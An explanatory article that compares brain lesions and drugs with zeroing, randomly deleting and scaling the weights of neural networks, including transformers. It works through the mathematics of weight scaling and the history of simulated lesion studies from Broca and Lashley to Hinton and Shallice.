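# Shrinking and amplifying a neural network's weights: the comparison with brain lesions and drugs

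## Lesions, drugs and network weights: the terms of the comparison

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another along connections of differing strength. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are neural networks. Nobody writes their abilities in by hand, so researchers studying how a trained network does something often deliberately disrupt it. They switch off some connections, weaken or strengthen others, and record which abilities get worse.

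Neurologists have drawn conclusions from brain damage in much the same way since the nineteenth century, and neural network researchers adopted their approach early. One of the first examples given in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020) is a reading network that Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice described in 1989. When Hinton and Shallice damaged it, for instance by cutting a small proportion of its connections, it behaved much like certain patients with acquired dyslexia, a loss of reading after brain injury. Weakening or strengthening all the connections at once can instead be compared to drugs that change how strongly brain cells affect one another.

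### Weights, activations and layers

Each connection in a network has a *weight*, a learned number that sets how strongly one unit's output affects another. A unit multiplies every number that reaches it by the weight on that connection, sums the products, adds a constant of its own (the bias) and puts the total through a fixed function $f$:

$$a_j = f\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i + b_j\Big)$$

The result, $a_j$, is the unit's *activation* for that input. The slope of $f$ is the unit's *gain*. Where the slope is steep, a small change in the total causes a large change in the activation. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the input to the next.

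The weights start out as random numbers. During training, a program repeatedly measures the error in the network's output, works out which direction of change in each weight would reduce it, and moves the weight slightly that way. *More than MACs* (2025) reports that language models usually have 33 to 70 billion weights, and some have more than a trillion. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations are computed anew for every input. A researcher who damages a weight therefore changes how the network processes every input, but can set an activation to zero for a single sentence.

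### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe part by part in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The program splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then adds to that list, and the running total at each position in the text is called the *residual stream*. Because every part takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, the stream is the only channel between layers or between positions, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in a formal proposition. Damage in an early layer can therefore disturb everything after it.

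An *attention head* brings information from earlier positions to the current one, using four matrices of weights. The query matrix turns the stream at the current position into a query vector $q_i$, and the key matrix turns the stream at each position so far into a key vector $k_j$. The head then computes

$$s_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors and softmax is a function that converts any list of numbers into positive shares that sum to 1. (The literature calls these shares "attention weights", but they are activations, since they change with every input.) The value matrix extracts content from each position, the head averages that content according to the shares, and the output matrix converts the average back to the width of the stream. Query and key settle where the information comes from; value and output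 settle what arrives.

If a researcher lesions a head by zeroing its query matrix, every product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is zero, so the shares are equal and the head outputs a flat average over all positions so far. Zeroing the key matrix has the same effect. Zeroing the value or output matrix makes the head's output zero.

A *feed-forward layer* follows the heads and processes each position separately. In current models such as Meta's Llama, it has three matrices. The up matrix maps the stream to a larger set of units, the gate matrix produces a multiplier for each unit, and the down matrix maps the products back to the width of the stream. Setting any one of the three to zero makes the layer's output zero, so lesions to the three can have different effects only when the damage is partial. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged these three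 kinds of matrix and the four in the heads, using five models of about a billion weights each.

*Layer normalisation* comes before each block of heads and each feed-forward layer. It subtracts the mean from the list of numbers, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Llama 2 uses a variant that skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. In both versions the division removes any overall change in the size of the stream, which matters when weights are multiplied by a constant. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

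### Broca's patient and Lashley's rats

In April 1861 a 50-year-old man named Leborgne came into the care of Paul Broca, a surgeon at the Bicêtre hospital in Paris. Leborgne had lived there for twenty-one years and could say only one syllable, "tan". He understood nearly everything people said. He could tell the time from a watch, and when Broca asked how long he had been at Bicêtre, he opened his hand four times and held up one finger. He died within a week. At the autopsy Broca found a cavity the size of a hen's egg in the left side of the brain. It was centred on the frontal lobe, and the damage was worst in a fold called the third frontal convolution.

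Broca concluded that a mental faculty that "can perish alone" while its neighbours survive must be a separate faculty. He was less certain about where speech was located in the brain. Leborgne had lost only his speech for ten years before paralysis spread down his right side, and Broca matched those ten years to a period when the softening was still confined to the frontal lobe. He called the link between speech and the frontal lobes extremely probable, but declined to say that a single convolution was responsible.

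Broca preserved his patient Leborgne's brain whole for a museum, and in 2007 Dronkers, Plaisant and colleagues scanned it with MRI for *Paul Broca's historic cases*. The damage extended far below the surface. It had destroyed the whole insula, a region deep inside the hemisphere, as Broca himself had noted, and the entire length of a major fibre bundle connecting the front of the hemisphere to the back. In *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M* (2015), Thiebaut de Schotten, Dell'Acqua and colleagues laid the lesion over a map of fibre tracts from 129 healthy adults and found that it cut connections to areas far from the wound. An intact region can fail when it loses its input, so damage in one place can cause the loss of a function carried out in another.

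Karl Lashley, an American psychologist, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from experiments on rats. He trained them to run mazes, removed pieces of cortex of different sizes from different places, and counted errors. *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior* (Lashley, 1930) reports that the effect on the maze habit depended almost entirely on how much cortex was damaged, and hardly at all on where. He named two principles, which W. W. Norton's textbook account, *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate*, quotes from his 1929 book. *Equipotentiality* is the capacity of any intact part to carry out the functions lost with another part. *Mass action* is the rule that performance of a complex function falls in proportion to the extent of the injury.

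Lashley accepted that parts of the cortex specialise. Only damage to the visual area abolished a rat's trained habit of choosing between a bright and a dark option. Yet destroying the visual area also ruined the maze habit, even in rats that had been blind throughout training. The same region could therefore be specialised for one habit and interchangeable with other regions for another. W. W. Norton reports that later psychologists offered a less mysterious explanation of the maze results. They suggested that a rat in a maze uses touch, smell, hearing and sight together, so each small lesion may remove a few localised associations out of many, and the losses only look like mass action.

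Broca studied the location of naturally occurring lesions, and Lashley varied the size of lesions he made himself. Roll and colleagues vary both, damaging each kind of matrix in each layer at several levels of severity.

### Dissociations

In a *dissociation*, damage harms one ability much more than another. The classic case is Leborgne's early years, when his speech was gone but his understanding was intact. But a dissociation can also arise even when the two abilities don't rely on separate parts. Lashley found that losing any 15 per cent or more of the cortex seriously disturbed a rat's habit of running a complex maze, while the habit of running a simple maze survived losses of up to 50 per cent. A rat missing 30 per cent would fail the complex maze and run the simple one, though on Lashley's account both depend on the same undivided tissue.

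A *double dissociation* is a pair of lesions with opposite patterns of impairment. In a well-known example described by Guest and colleagues, four patients with brain inflammation from the herpes virus had great difficulty identifying living things such as a spider or a duck, but did better with objects such as an umbrella. Two stroke patients in other studies did better with living things than with objects. Neuropsychologists give double dissociations more weight because a difference in difficulty alone cannot easily produce both patterns, but whether even they prove that two abilities have separate parts is disputed.

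### How a drug acts

Brain cells signal to one another at synapses. The sending cell releases a chemical transmitter, which binds to molecules on the receiving cell called *receptors*. *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics* (2021) lists the number of receptors and their efficacy among the factors that determine how strongly a signal affects the receiving cell. A drug that acts on receptors therefore alters something close to what a weight stands for.

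An *agonist* is a drug that activates a receptor, and an *antagonist* blocks it. A competitive antagonist occupies the receptor without activating it, and according to the University of Edinburgh's pharmacology pages, a high enough dose of agonist can always overcome it. The *dose-response curve* plots a drug's effect against its dose. It usually has an S shape on a logarithmic dose scale, with little effect at low doses, a rise over a fairly narrow range, and almost no increase beyond that. The *EC50* is the dose that produces half of the maximal effect. Some researchers now plot the same kind of curve for networks, with a multiplier on the weights in place of the dose.

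*Neuromodulators* are the brain's own chemicals, such as dopamine, serotonin and acetylcholine, that change how strongly many neurons affect one another. According to *Unveiling the Synaptic Function and Structure Using Paired Recordings*, a few small clusters of neurons deep in the brain make most of them, send long fibres to many areas of cortex, and release chemicals that can diffuse to distant receptors. However, the traditional view that one chemical spreads throughout the whole cortex may be too simple. In a detailed simulation of rat cortex, *Quantitative anatomy and biophysical modeling of ascending neuromodulatory systems* found that sparse acetylcholine fibres reproduced the known effects better than high levels of diffusion did, and concluded that this view needs rethinking.

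A drug's effect is graded, because the dose can take any value, and usually reversible, because the body clears the drug. The effect is also spread out, because the drug acts wherever it meets its receptor. A lesion destroys tissue in one place, and the tissue does not grow back.

Some drug effects, however, outlast the drug. Aspirin permanently disables the enzyme it targets, so its effect lasts until the body makes new enzyme. Repeated doses also change the brain. According to StatPearls (2025), a medical reference work, long exposure to an agonist typically reduces the number of receptors, and long exposure to an antagonist typically increases it. Lesions can also be temporary. Thiebaut de Schotten and colleagues describe a case from shortly before Broca met Leborgne, in which the physician Ernest Auburtin pressed a blade lightly against the exposed frontal lobe of a man who had shot himself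 in the head. The man's speech stopped in the middle of a word and returned when the pressure ceased.

### Matching the network to the brain

The literature proposes three main pairings between a change to a network and an event in a brain. Each is loose somewhere.

| Change to the network | Proposed counterpart in the brain | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Set all the weights or activations of one part to zero | A local lesion, such as a stroke or surgery | A stroke follows the blood supply and cuts passing fibres; the network experimenter picks a matrix or a head |
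| Set a random fraction of the weights to zero | Diffuse loss of cells or synapses, as in Alzheimer's disease | Disease takes years and the brain adapts meanwhile; the network loses everything at once |
| Multiply a set of weights by one factor, α | A change in synaptic strength or gain, as from a drug or neuromodulator | A drug acts only where its receptor is; α changes every weight in the set alike |

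In the experiments of Roll and colleagues, zeroing a whole matrix is the extreme case of zeroing weights at random. They pick a matrix and a severity *s* between 0 and 1, then set each weight in the matrix to zero with probability *s*. At *s* = 0.25, about a quarter of the weights, scattered through the matrix, become zero, and at *s* = 1 all of them do. Older work used random deletion as a direct model of disease. *Effects of Compensation, Connectivity and Tau in a Computational Model* (2011) describes models of Alzheimer's disease by Ruppin and Reggia, who deleted synapses or neurons at random and then multiplied all the surviving weights by one factor to make up part of the lost input. This procedure combines random zeroing with uniform boosting, which represents the brain's own repair.

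The third pairing rests on an equivalence that Guest and colleagues point out: multiplying all of a unit's incoming weights by a constant has the same effect as changing its gain, which modellers had already used to represent faulty neuromodulation. They are much more sceptical of finer matches between types of network damage and types of brain damage. Some modellers had treated cut connections as damage to white matter (the brain's fibres) and random noise on the weights as damage to grey matter (its cell bodies), and one group had used this contrast to explain why two diseases harm knowledge of living things differently. Guest and colleagues rebuilt that group's network. When they trained it on one set of items, cutting connections caused an even loss across categories, but when they trained it on an earlier set from the same research programme, the damaged network named animals better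 than artefacts. The pattern that modellers had attributed to the type of damage came from the statistics of the training items.

### What the network experimenter can do

The most obvious advantage of experimenting on an artificial network rather than a brain is exactness. A neuroscientist records from a small sample of neurons and, even with a full wiring diagram, does not know how strong the connections are. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher who studies artificial networks, points out that an experimenter can read every weight in such a network, record every unit's response to millions of inputs without noise, silence any unit and edit any single connection.

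Changes to the weights are also completely reversible, since the saved weights can be reloaded. Switching living neurons off and on with light or drugs is less clean. The Scientist's *Complications of Brain Manipulations* reports a study of rats and songbirds in which briefly stimulating or silencing one area may have affected behaviour through other areas.

Lesion experiments are easier to repeat on a neural network than on a brain. Broca had one dying patient and no examination from before the illness. Two neuroscientists can study the same species but cannot study the same neuron for long, whereas any laboratory can download the same network. Repetition is also necessary, because two random lesions of equal severity damage different weights and can have different effects. Guest and colleagues advise damaging a network many times at each level of severity and averaging the results. Roll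 and colleagues made 2,528 lesions and scored 112,426 responses.

Lesions in a network are easy to repeat, which also permits experiments that are hardly possible in animals. Neuro4ML, an online course, describes a small network that played the arcade game Space Invaders, with 12 inputs, 6 outputs and a single unit in between. Fakhar and Hilgetag first silenced its units one at a time. If two units do the same job in parallel, silencing either one changes nothing, and both look useless. So Fakhar and Hilgetag also silenced units in many combinations and measured what each contributed with and without the others. This ranked the units differently from silencing them one at a time.

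## What multiplying weights by a constant does to a network's computation

Silencing a unit removes it from the computation, whereas multiplying weights by 0.8 leaves every unit and connection in place. The effect of the multiplication depends on the operations the network applies between one set of weights and the next. In the simplest networks, a short formula gives the effect exactly. In a transformer, the same multiplication can change which words the network draws on or have no effect, depending on which weight matrix is multiplied.

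### Networks without biases

The simplest case uses the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, a common choice for a unit's function $f$. A ReLU outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any positive α,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha z) = \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$$

so multiplying the total by α multiplies the output by α, and a silent unit stays silent.

Suppose a network has $L$ layers of weights and no biases, and a researcher multiplies every weight by α. The totals in the first layer change by a factor of α, and so do the activations. The second layer receives inputs that are already α times their old size and multiplies them by weights that are also α times their old size, so its activations change by α². Each further layer adds another factor, and the final outputs change by

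$$f(x;\,\alpha w) = \alpha^{L} f(x;\,w)$$

Mathematicians call such a function *homogeneous* of order $L$. Every output changes by the same factor, so the ranking of the answers can't change. The probabilities can, because softmax depends on the differences between the outputs, and these grow or shrink with the outputs. Take a network with three layers that gives three possible answers the outputs 2, 1 and 0:

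| α | Factor on the outputs (α³) | Outputs | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.512 | 1.02, 0.51, 0 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.18 |
| 1 | 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| 1.2 | 1.728 | 3.46, 1.73, 0 | 0.83, 0.15, 0.03 |

Whether this counts as damage depends on the test. A researcher who scores only the top answer will find no change at any positive α. If the network draws its answers at random according to the probabilities, it gives the top answer 51 per cent of the time at α = 0.8, down from 67 per cent. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, also changes, but a little shrinking would make an overconfident network predict better.

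The same α changes the outputs of a deep network much more than those of a shallow one. Shrinking all the weights by 10 per cent multiplies the outputs of a three-layer network by 0.73. In a 30-layer network the factor is 0.04, and the probabilities in the example become 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, which is close to uniform.

The layers need not share one factor. As *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) points out, the output stays the same whenever the factors multiply to 1, so scaling three layers by 2, 5 and 0.1 leaves the function unchanged. The exponent also depends on $f$. If each unit squares the output of its ReLU, three layers give α⁷ instead of α³, by a formula in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025). The same paper shows that some well-known image-recognition networks, including ResNet without its normalisation layers and VGG, come close to the α-to-the-$L$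 rule. Softmax attention and normalisation layers fall outside the paper's definition, because their outputs are bounded however large their inputs become.

### What biases change

Multiplying a unit's weights by a constant without scaling its bias changes which inputs the unit responds to, as well as how strongly it responds. For example, a ReLU unit with one input $x$, a weight of 2 and a bias of −1 has a total of $2x - 1$, so it fires when $x$ is above 0.5. Halving the weight makes the total $x - 1$, which raises the threshold to 1. An input of 0.8 used to produce an output of 0.6 and now produces 0. Doubling the original weight instead lowers the threshold to 0.25.

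Halving the bias too would repair this unit. Its total would be $x - 0.5$, with the old threshold and half the old output. But scaling every weight and every bias by the same α doesn't restore the simple rule in a network with several layers. Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues (2022), in *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, work through the two-layer case:

$$f(x) = w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

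Scaling $w_1$, $b_1$ and $w_2$ by $\alpha$ multiplies the first term by $\alpha^2$. To keep the two terms in proportion, $b_2$ must also be multiplied by $\alpha^2$. In general, a bias in layer $l$ must be multiplied by $\alpha^l$, because the weighted input it is added to has been scaled by that factor.

If the weights are scaled but the biases are not, the ranking of answers can change. Suppose the weighted part of a two-layer network gives 3 to answer A and 1 to answer B, and the output biases add nothing to A and 1.5 to B. A wins by 3 to 2.5. At α = 0.7, the weighted parts are multiplied by 0.7² = 0.49, which reduces them to 1.47 and 0.49, and B wins by 1.99 to 1.47. As α approaches zero, the outputs approach the output biases, and the network gives the same answer to every input.

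### Scaling as a change of gain

Many older models of brain function use the *sigmoid* instead of the ReLU. It is an S-shaped function that converts any total into a number between 0 and 1:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gain of γ steepens the curve, and the unit then outputs $\sigma(\gamma z)$. Since $z$ is a weighted sum, multiplying the sum by γ is the same as multiplying each weight in it by γ, as long as the bias changes too:

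$$\sigma\Big(\gamma\big(\textstyle\sum_i w_i a_i + b\big)\Big) = \sigma\Big(\textstyle\sum_i (\gamma w_i)\, a_i + \gamma b\Big)$$

In *The Interchangeability of Learning Rate and Gain in Backpropagation Neural Networks* (1996), Thimm, Moerland and Fiesler proved this equivalence for whole networks, working up from the input layer and treating the bias as a weight on an input that is always 1. They also proved that the equivalence survives training if the learning rate (the size of each training step) changes by a factor of γ². The result was useful for optical hardware, where the components fix the gain at an awkward value, because the builder can compensate by changing the starting weights and the learning rate.

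The same factor appears in recent work on noradrenaline, a neuromodulator. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) treats the gain $g$ as a multiplier on the weights $w$. The network computes its outputs with the *effective weights* $gw$, while training adjusts $w$. A temporary rise in gain makes each training step $g^2$ times as large when measured in effective weights. Changing the gain therefore also changes how fast a network learns, unless its weights are fixed.

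Scaling the weights of a sigmoid network can change the ranking of its answers, even if the network has no biases. The sigmoid curve flattens near 1, so a unit close to its ceiling gains less from larger weights than a unit in the middle of its range. Suppose two hidden units have totals of 1 and 4, which give activations of 0.73 and 0.98. The weight from the first to answer A is 5, and the weight from the second to answer B is 4, so B scores higher, 3.93 to 3.66. Doubling every weight raises the activations to 0.88 and nearly 1, and A then scores higher, 8.8 to 8.0.

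The equivalence with gain also holds only for a unit's *incoming* weights. Scaling its outgoing weights changes the height of its response curve instead. The two have the same effect for a ReLU without a bias, but not for a sigmoid. Tsuda, Pate and colleagues (2021) make this point about a recurrent network in *Neuromodulators generate multiple context-relevant behaviors in a recurrent neural network*. They represent a neuromodulator as a factor $m$ on the weights, and compare $m\,\sigma(x)$, where $x$ is the current flowing into a unit, with $\sigma(gx)$. Unless $m = 1$, no fixed gain $g$ makes these equal at every $x$. At $m = 2$ and a positive current, no gain makes them equal, because $2\sigma(x)$ is above 1 and a sigmoid never reaches 1.

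Tsuda and colleagues conclude that weight modulation and gain modulation are different mechanisms. That is too strong for the case where $m$ multiplies every recurrent weight. Without outside input or noise, their equation for the currents is

$$\tau\dot{x} = -x + m\,W\,\sigma(x)$$

where τ sets how fast the currents change. Writing $x = my$ turns it into

$$\tau\dot{y} = -y + W\,\sigma(my)$$

which is the equation for a network with the original weights and a gain of $m$. The currents differ by a constant factor, but the units fire at the same rates in both networks if they start in matching states. The mechanisms do come apart when input arrives from outside at its old strength, because that input is then $m$ times weaker in the rescaled equation. They also come apart when the factor applies to only some of the units, as many of the brain's own neuromodulators do.

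The word "gain" covers two operations in this literature. In *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapt language models to new subjects by learning one multiplier for each number that enters the attention layer's output matrix. They compare this to gain modulation in the cortex, where a neuron responds more or less strongly without changing what it responds to. Their multipliers change the height of a signal, as scaling a neuron's outgoing weights does. They also prove that scaling by positive multipliers can't produce output in any direction that the original matrix couldn't already produce, and can only change the mixture of directions. Small changes can still be useful. In one model with 774 million weights, all the learned multipliers lay between 0.94 and 1.06.

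### Inside attention and feed-forward layers

An attention head uses its four matrices in two places, and scaling has a different effect in each. With the residual stream written as a matrix $X$, one row for each position in the text, *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) gives the head's computation as

$$\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X W_Q W_K^{\top} X^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) X W_V W_O$$

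The query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, produce the attention scores that go into the softmax, so multiplying both by α multiplies every score by α². For example, two positions with scores of 2 and 0 receive attention shares of 0.88 and 0.12. At α = 0.7 the scores become 0.98 and 0, and attention flattens to shares of 0.73 and 0.27. At α = 0 the head takes a flat average, as it does after a lesion to its query matrix.

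Scaling can change which answer leads, even though it never changes the order of the shares. Suppose the first position supplies 1 unit of support for answer A and the second supplies 4 units for answer B. With shares of 0.88 and 0.12, A leads by 0.88 to 0.48. With shares of 0.73 and 0.27, B leads by 1.08 to 0.73. In the bias-free ReLU network, scaling changes only how confident the answer is.

Flattening does far more damage when there are many positions to attend to. If one relevant position has a score of 8 and 999 irrelevant ones have scores of 0, the relevant position receives a 0.75 share of the attention. Its share drops to 0.39 at α = 0.9 and to 0.05 at α = 0.7. Shrinking the weights therefore disrupts a head that finds a single word in a long text much more than a head that chooses between two candidates, even if their attention was equally lopsided before.

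The value and output matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, are outside the softmax, so scaling both by α multiplies the head's contribution to the residual stream by α² without changing its attention shares. When α is below 1, the head collects the same information from the same positions but adds less of it.

Some models use *QK-Norm*, which normalises each query and key vector after it is computed, so multiplying the query and key matrices by a constant doesn't change the scores that enter the softmax. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* that Alibaba's Qwen3 models use QK-Norm, while Meta's original Llama design does not. Shrinking the query and key weights by 30 per cent would therefore flatten attention in a Llama model but leave it intact in Qwen3. That difference would come from the models' designs, so it wouldn't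 show how much either model depends on attention.

Multiplying all the weights in a Llama-type feed-forward layer by a constant α affects some units more than others. The up and down matrices each contribute a factor of α, but the gate matrix's output passes through a function called SiLU, which multiplies a number by its own sigmoid. SiLU gives 1.76 for an input of 2 and 1.12 for an input of 1.4, so multiplying the gate weights by 0.7 reduces this unit's multiplier to 0.64 of its old value. For a few units, the multiplier grows in magnitude. For example, SiLU gives −0.24 for an input of −2 and −0.28 for an input of −1.4.

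### Around layer normalisation

Layer normalisation removes any overall change in size, so it can cancel some scalings completely. According to Kunin and colleagues, in a network without residual connections, scaling the weights just before a normalisation layer has no effect, and only the scale of the last layer affects the output.

In most current language models, by contrast, a block normalises only its own copy of the stream:

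$$h' = h + F(\operatorname{Norm}(h))$$

Here $h$ is the stream and $F$ is an attention or feed-forward block. Liu and colleagues point out that the two terms react differently to scaling. Doubling $h$ doubles the first term and leaves the second unchanged, while shrinking the weights in $F$ shrinks only the second term. The next normalisation removes any change in the overall size of the sum, but it can't undo a change in the two terms' relative sizes.

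Suppose a network's stream holds two numbers. It starts with the token embedding, (3, 0), and an attention block adds (0, 3). The sum is (3, 3), which the normalisation divides by its root mean square to give (1, 1). Scaling the block's value and output matrices by 0.7 each multiplies its contribution by 0.49, so the block adds (0, 1.47) and the next block receives (1.27, 0.62). If the embedding is also scaled by 0.7, the next block receives (1.16, 0.81), which is closer to the original. The normalisation cancels the change completely only if the embedding is scaled by 0.49 too.

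This arrangement also stops the factors from compounding as they do in a plain ReLU network. Each block receives an input of standard size however much the earlier blocks have shrunk, so at α = 0.9 an attention block contributes roughly 0.81 of its usual amount whether it is the second or the thirtieth. The change in content does accumulate, because each block receives a mixture with too much of the embedding and too little of the earlier blocks' output, and passes on a more distorted one. If the block weights are zero, the stream at each position contains only the current token's embedding, and the model predicts the next word from that token alone.

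A final normalisation fixes the size of the stream before the output matrix, so scaling that matrix by α multiplies the scores by α. This changes the network's confidence but keeps the ranking, as in the ReLU network. Some models use the same matrix for the embedding and the output, so scaling it also changes the mixture at the bottom of the network.

"Scaling all the weights" is ambiguous in a transformer because normalisation layers have learned multipliers, which an experimenter may or may not count as weights. If the multipliers shrink by α too, queries and keys each scale by α² and the attention scores scale by α⁴. At α = 0.7, this multiplies the scores by 0.24, instead of 0.49 if the multipliers are left unchanged.

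Liu and colleagues trained pairs of language models and forced the weight matrices in each pair to take very different sizes during training, while keeping the ratio of the learning rate to the weight size the same. Over 26 comparisons, the training error differed by a median of 0.0025, less than the 0.011 between two runs that started from different random weights. When they removed QK-Norm from one of their smaller models, the difference rose from 0.0023 to 0.0052, and it reached 0.0184 when they also froze the multipliers in the normalisation layers. So the multipliers seem to help a network adjust to the size of its weights as it learns, though Liu and colleagues say the mechanism is still unexplained. A network cannot adjust in this way if its weights are scaled after training.

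### One function, many sets of weights

Scaling also shows that a weight's size can be ambiguous. If we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number $c$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$, the unit's activation becomes $c$ times as large, but the smaller outgoing weights cancel the increase and the network computes exactly the same function. This *rescaling symmetry* applies to every hidden unit separately, and *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) calls the resulting family of equivalent networks a "scale orbit".

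The simplest example is a chain of two connections through one unit, with a positive input. If the weights are 1 and 1, the chain multiplies its input by 1. If they are 10 and 0.1, it does the same. No test of the network's behaviour could tell the two apart, but perturbing the weights can:

| Change to each weight | Result for (1, 1) | Result for (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
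| Add 0.1 | 1.21 | 2.02 |
| Add 10 per cent of its own size | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Set to zero if below 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Uniform scaling affects both versions equally, because the factor of $c$ cancels. So does deleting connections at random, since removing either weight breaks the chain. Adding noise of a fixed size affects them differently, because the same disturbance is small relative to 10 and large relative to 0.1. Removing the smallest weights first also affects them differently. A network's sensitivity to noise, or to the loss of its small weights, therefore depends partly on which of several equivalent sets of weights it uses to compute its function. This matters for the older simulations that used random noise on the weights to represent damage to the brain's grey matter, because two networks with identical behaviour could show different "symptoms" at the same noise level.

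Rankings of units have the same problem. Researchers sometimes judge a unit's importance by how much its activation varies from input to input. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves that rescaling can put units in any order by this measure without changing the network's function. Suppose unit A has a variance of 4 and an outgoing weight of 1, while unit B has a variance of 1 and an outgoing weight of 3. A ranks above B. Multiplying B's incoming weights by 3 and dividing its outgoing weight by 3 raises B's variance to 9, which puts B above A. Multiplying each unit's variance by the square of its outgoing weight avoids the problem, since this gives 4 for A and 9 for B both before and after the rescaling.

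A similar dispute arose over *sharpness*, a measure of how much a network's error rises after small changes to its weights. Many researchers hoped it would predict how well a network handles new data. The standard version changes under rescaling, so later versions scale the disturbance to the size of each weight, as in the third row of the table. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested such versions, mostly on transformers, and found that sharpness correlated with training settings such as the learning rate, but not well with performance on new data. Correcting for rescaling also leaves other sources of arbitrariness. For example, *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) lists networks that differ only in having a unit duplicated, with the outgoing weights of both copies halved. Deleting one copy then does half the damage of deleting the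 original.

Transformers have their own forms of the symmetry, and Ding (2026), in *A Mesoscopic View of Transformer Weights Through Row and Column Scale Fields*, tested them on a trained model of about 70 million weights. He studied pairs of matrices that share a set of internal channels: query and key, value and output, and the up and down projections. Scaling one side of a channel up and the other down by the same factor changed the model's error only in the seventh decimal place, about the limit of the arithmetic's precision. Ding then evened out the product of the two sides across channels, weakening strong channels and strengthening weak ones, while keeping each matrix's overall size fixed. The error rose by 0.14 for query and key (about 15 per cent higher perplexity), 0.07 for value and output, and 0.01 for up and down. The evidence comes from a single model, but it agrees with the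 algebra that the error depends on a channel's strength relative to the other channels, however that strength is divided between the two matrices.

In practice, training limits how lopsided that division becomes. Most language models train with *weight decay*, which pulls weights towards zero and in effect penalises the sum of their squares. That sum is 2 for the weights 1 and 1 and about 100 for 10 and 0.1, so weight decay favours the balanced pair. Ding cites earlier work by Kobayashi and colleagues that found approximately this balance in Llama 2, and in his own runs the two sides of a channel tended to grow or shrink together. Extreme pairs like 10 and 0.1 are therefore unlikely within these matched matrices, which makes fixed-size noise less misleading there than it would be if the weights could be split in any proportion. But balanced channels can still differ in strength, and noise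 of a fixed size disturbs a weak channel proportionally more.

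## Removing connections at random compared with shrinking all of them

Cutting a random 30 per cent of a unit's incoming connections reduces its total input, on average, by as much as multiplying all of its incoming weights by 0.7. Unlike shrinking every weight, random cutting gives a different result each time. Whether a particular damaged network behaves like the average depends on how many connections contribute to each unit's total.

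### The first damaged networks

C. C. Wood published one of the earliest simulated lesion studies, *Variations on a Theme of Lashley*, in 1978. *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* (Bullinaria and Chater, 1993) describes it as a simple demonstration in which damaging a network that had learned to associate patterns produced something like dissociations between them. Tim Shallice objected that Wood had separated individual associations instead of independent tasks, and that the network was so small that single units and connections strongly influenced everything it did.

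Shallice's own work with Geoffrey Hinton modelled a real disorder with a larger network. People with *deep dyslexia*, a form of acquired dyslexia, make errors of meaning, such as reading NIGHT as "sleep". Nearly all also make visual errors, such as reading SCANDAL as "sandals", and existing theories did not explain why the two occur together. *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) describes how the network that Hinton and Shallice published in 1991 produced the same mixture of errors.

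Hinton and Shallice chose 40 words of three or four letters from five categories: indoor objects, animals, body parts, foods and outdoor objects. The network had 28 input units, each standing for one letter in one position, and 68 output units, each standing for a feature of meaning such as "has legs" or "found on farms". A layer of 40 intermediate units linked the letters to the features. Another 60 "clean-up" units received signals from the feature units and sent signals back. Hinton and Shallice included only a random quarter of the possible connections between layers, about 3,300 in total.

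For each word, the network updated its units seven times. After about 1,000 passes through the 40 words, every feature unit was within 0.1 of its correct value. The letters only had to evoke a rough version of a word's meaning at first, because the loop through the clean-up units then moved the pattern step by step towards the exact one. A stable pattern that nearby patterns move towards is called an *attractor*.

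Hinton and Shallice then removed random units from a layer, removed random connections between two layers, or added random noise to the weights. They made ten versions of each lesion and tested all 40 words on each version. The damaged network's output usually differed a little from every correct meaning, so they needed a rule for what counted as an answer. They took the cosine of the angle between the output and each word's meaning, both of which were lists of 68 numbers. The cosine is 1 when the lists are proportional. They counted the word with the highest cosine as the answer if its cosine was above 0.8 and at least 0.05 higher than the next best, and otherwise recorded an omission.

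When the network got CAT wrong, it could answer "cot" (a visual error), "dog" (an error of meaning), "rat" (both) or "mug" (neither). Lesions at every site but one produced the first three types more often than random answering would. Damage near the letters tended to cause more visual errors and damage near the features more errors of meaning, but even damage confined to the clean-up loop caused more visual errors than chance would. Plaut and Shallice attribute this to the attractors. CAT and COT share two letters, so they start the network in similar states, and a lesion that distorts the attractors can lead the network from one word to the other's meaning.

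The network often kept some information about a word even when its response was an omission. Removing every connection from the feature units to the clean-up units reduced correct answers to 40 per cent, and most of the errors were omissions. In 91.7 per cent of these omissions, the output was still closest to the correct category, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance.

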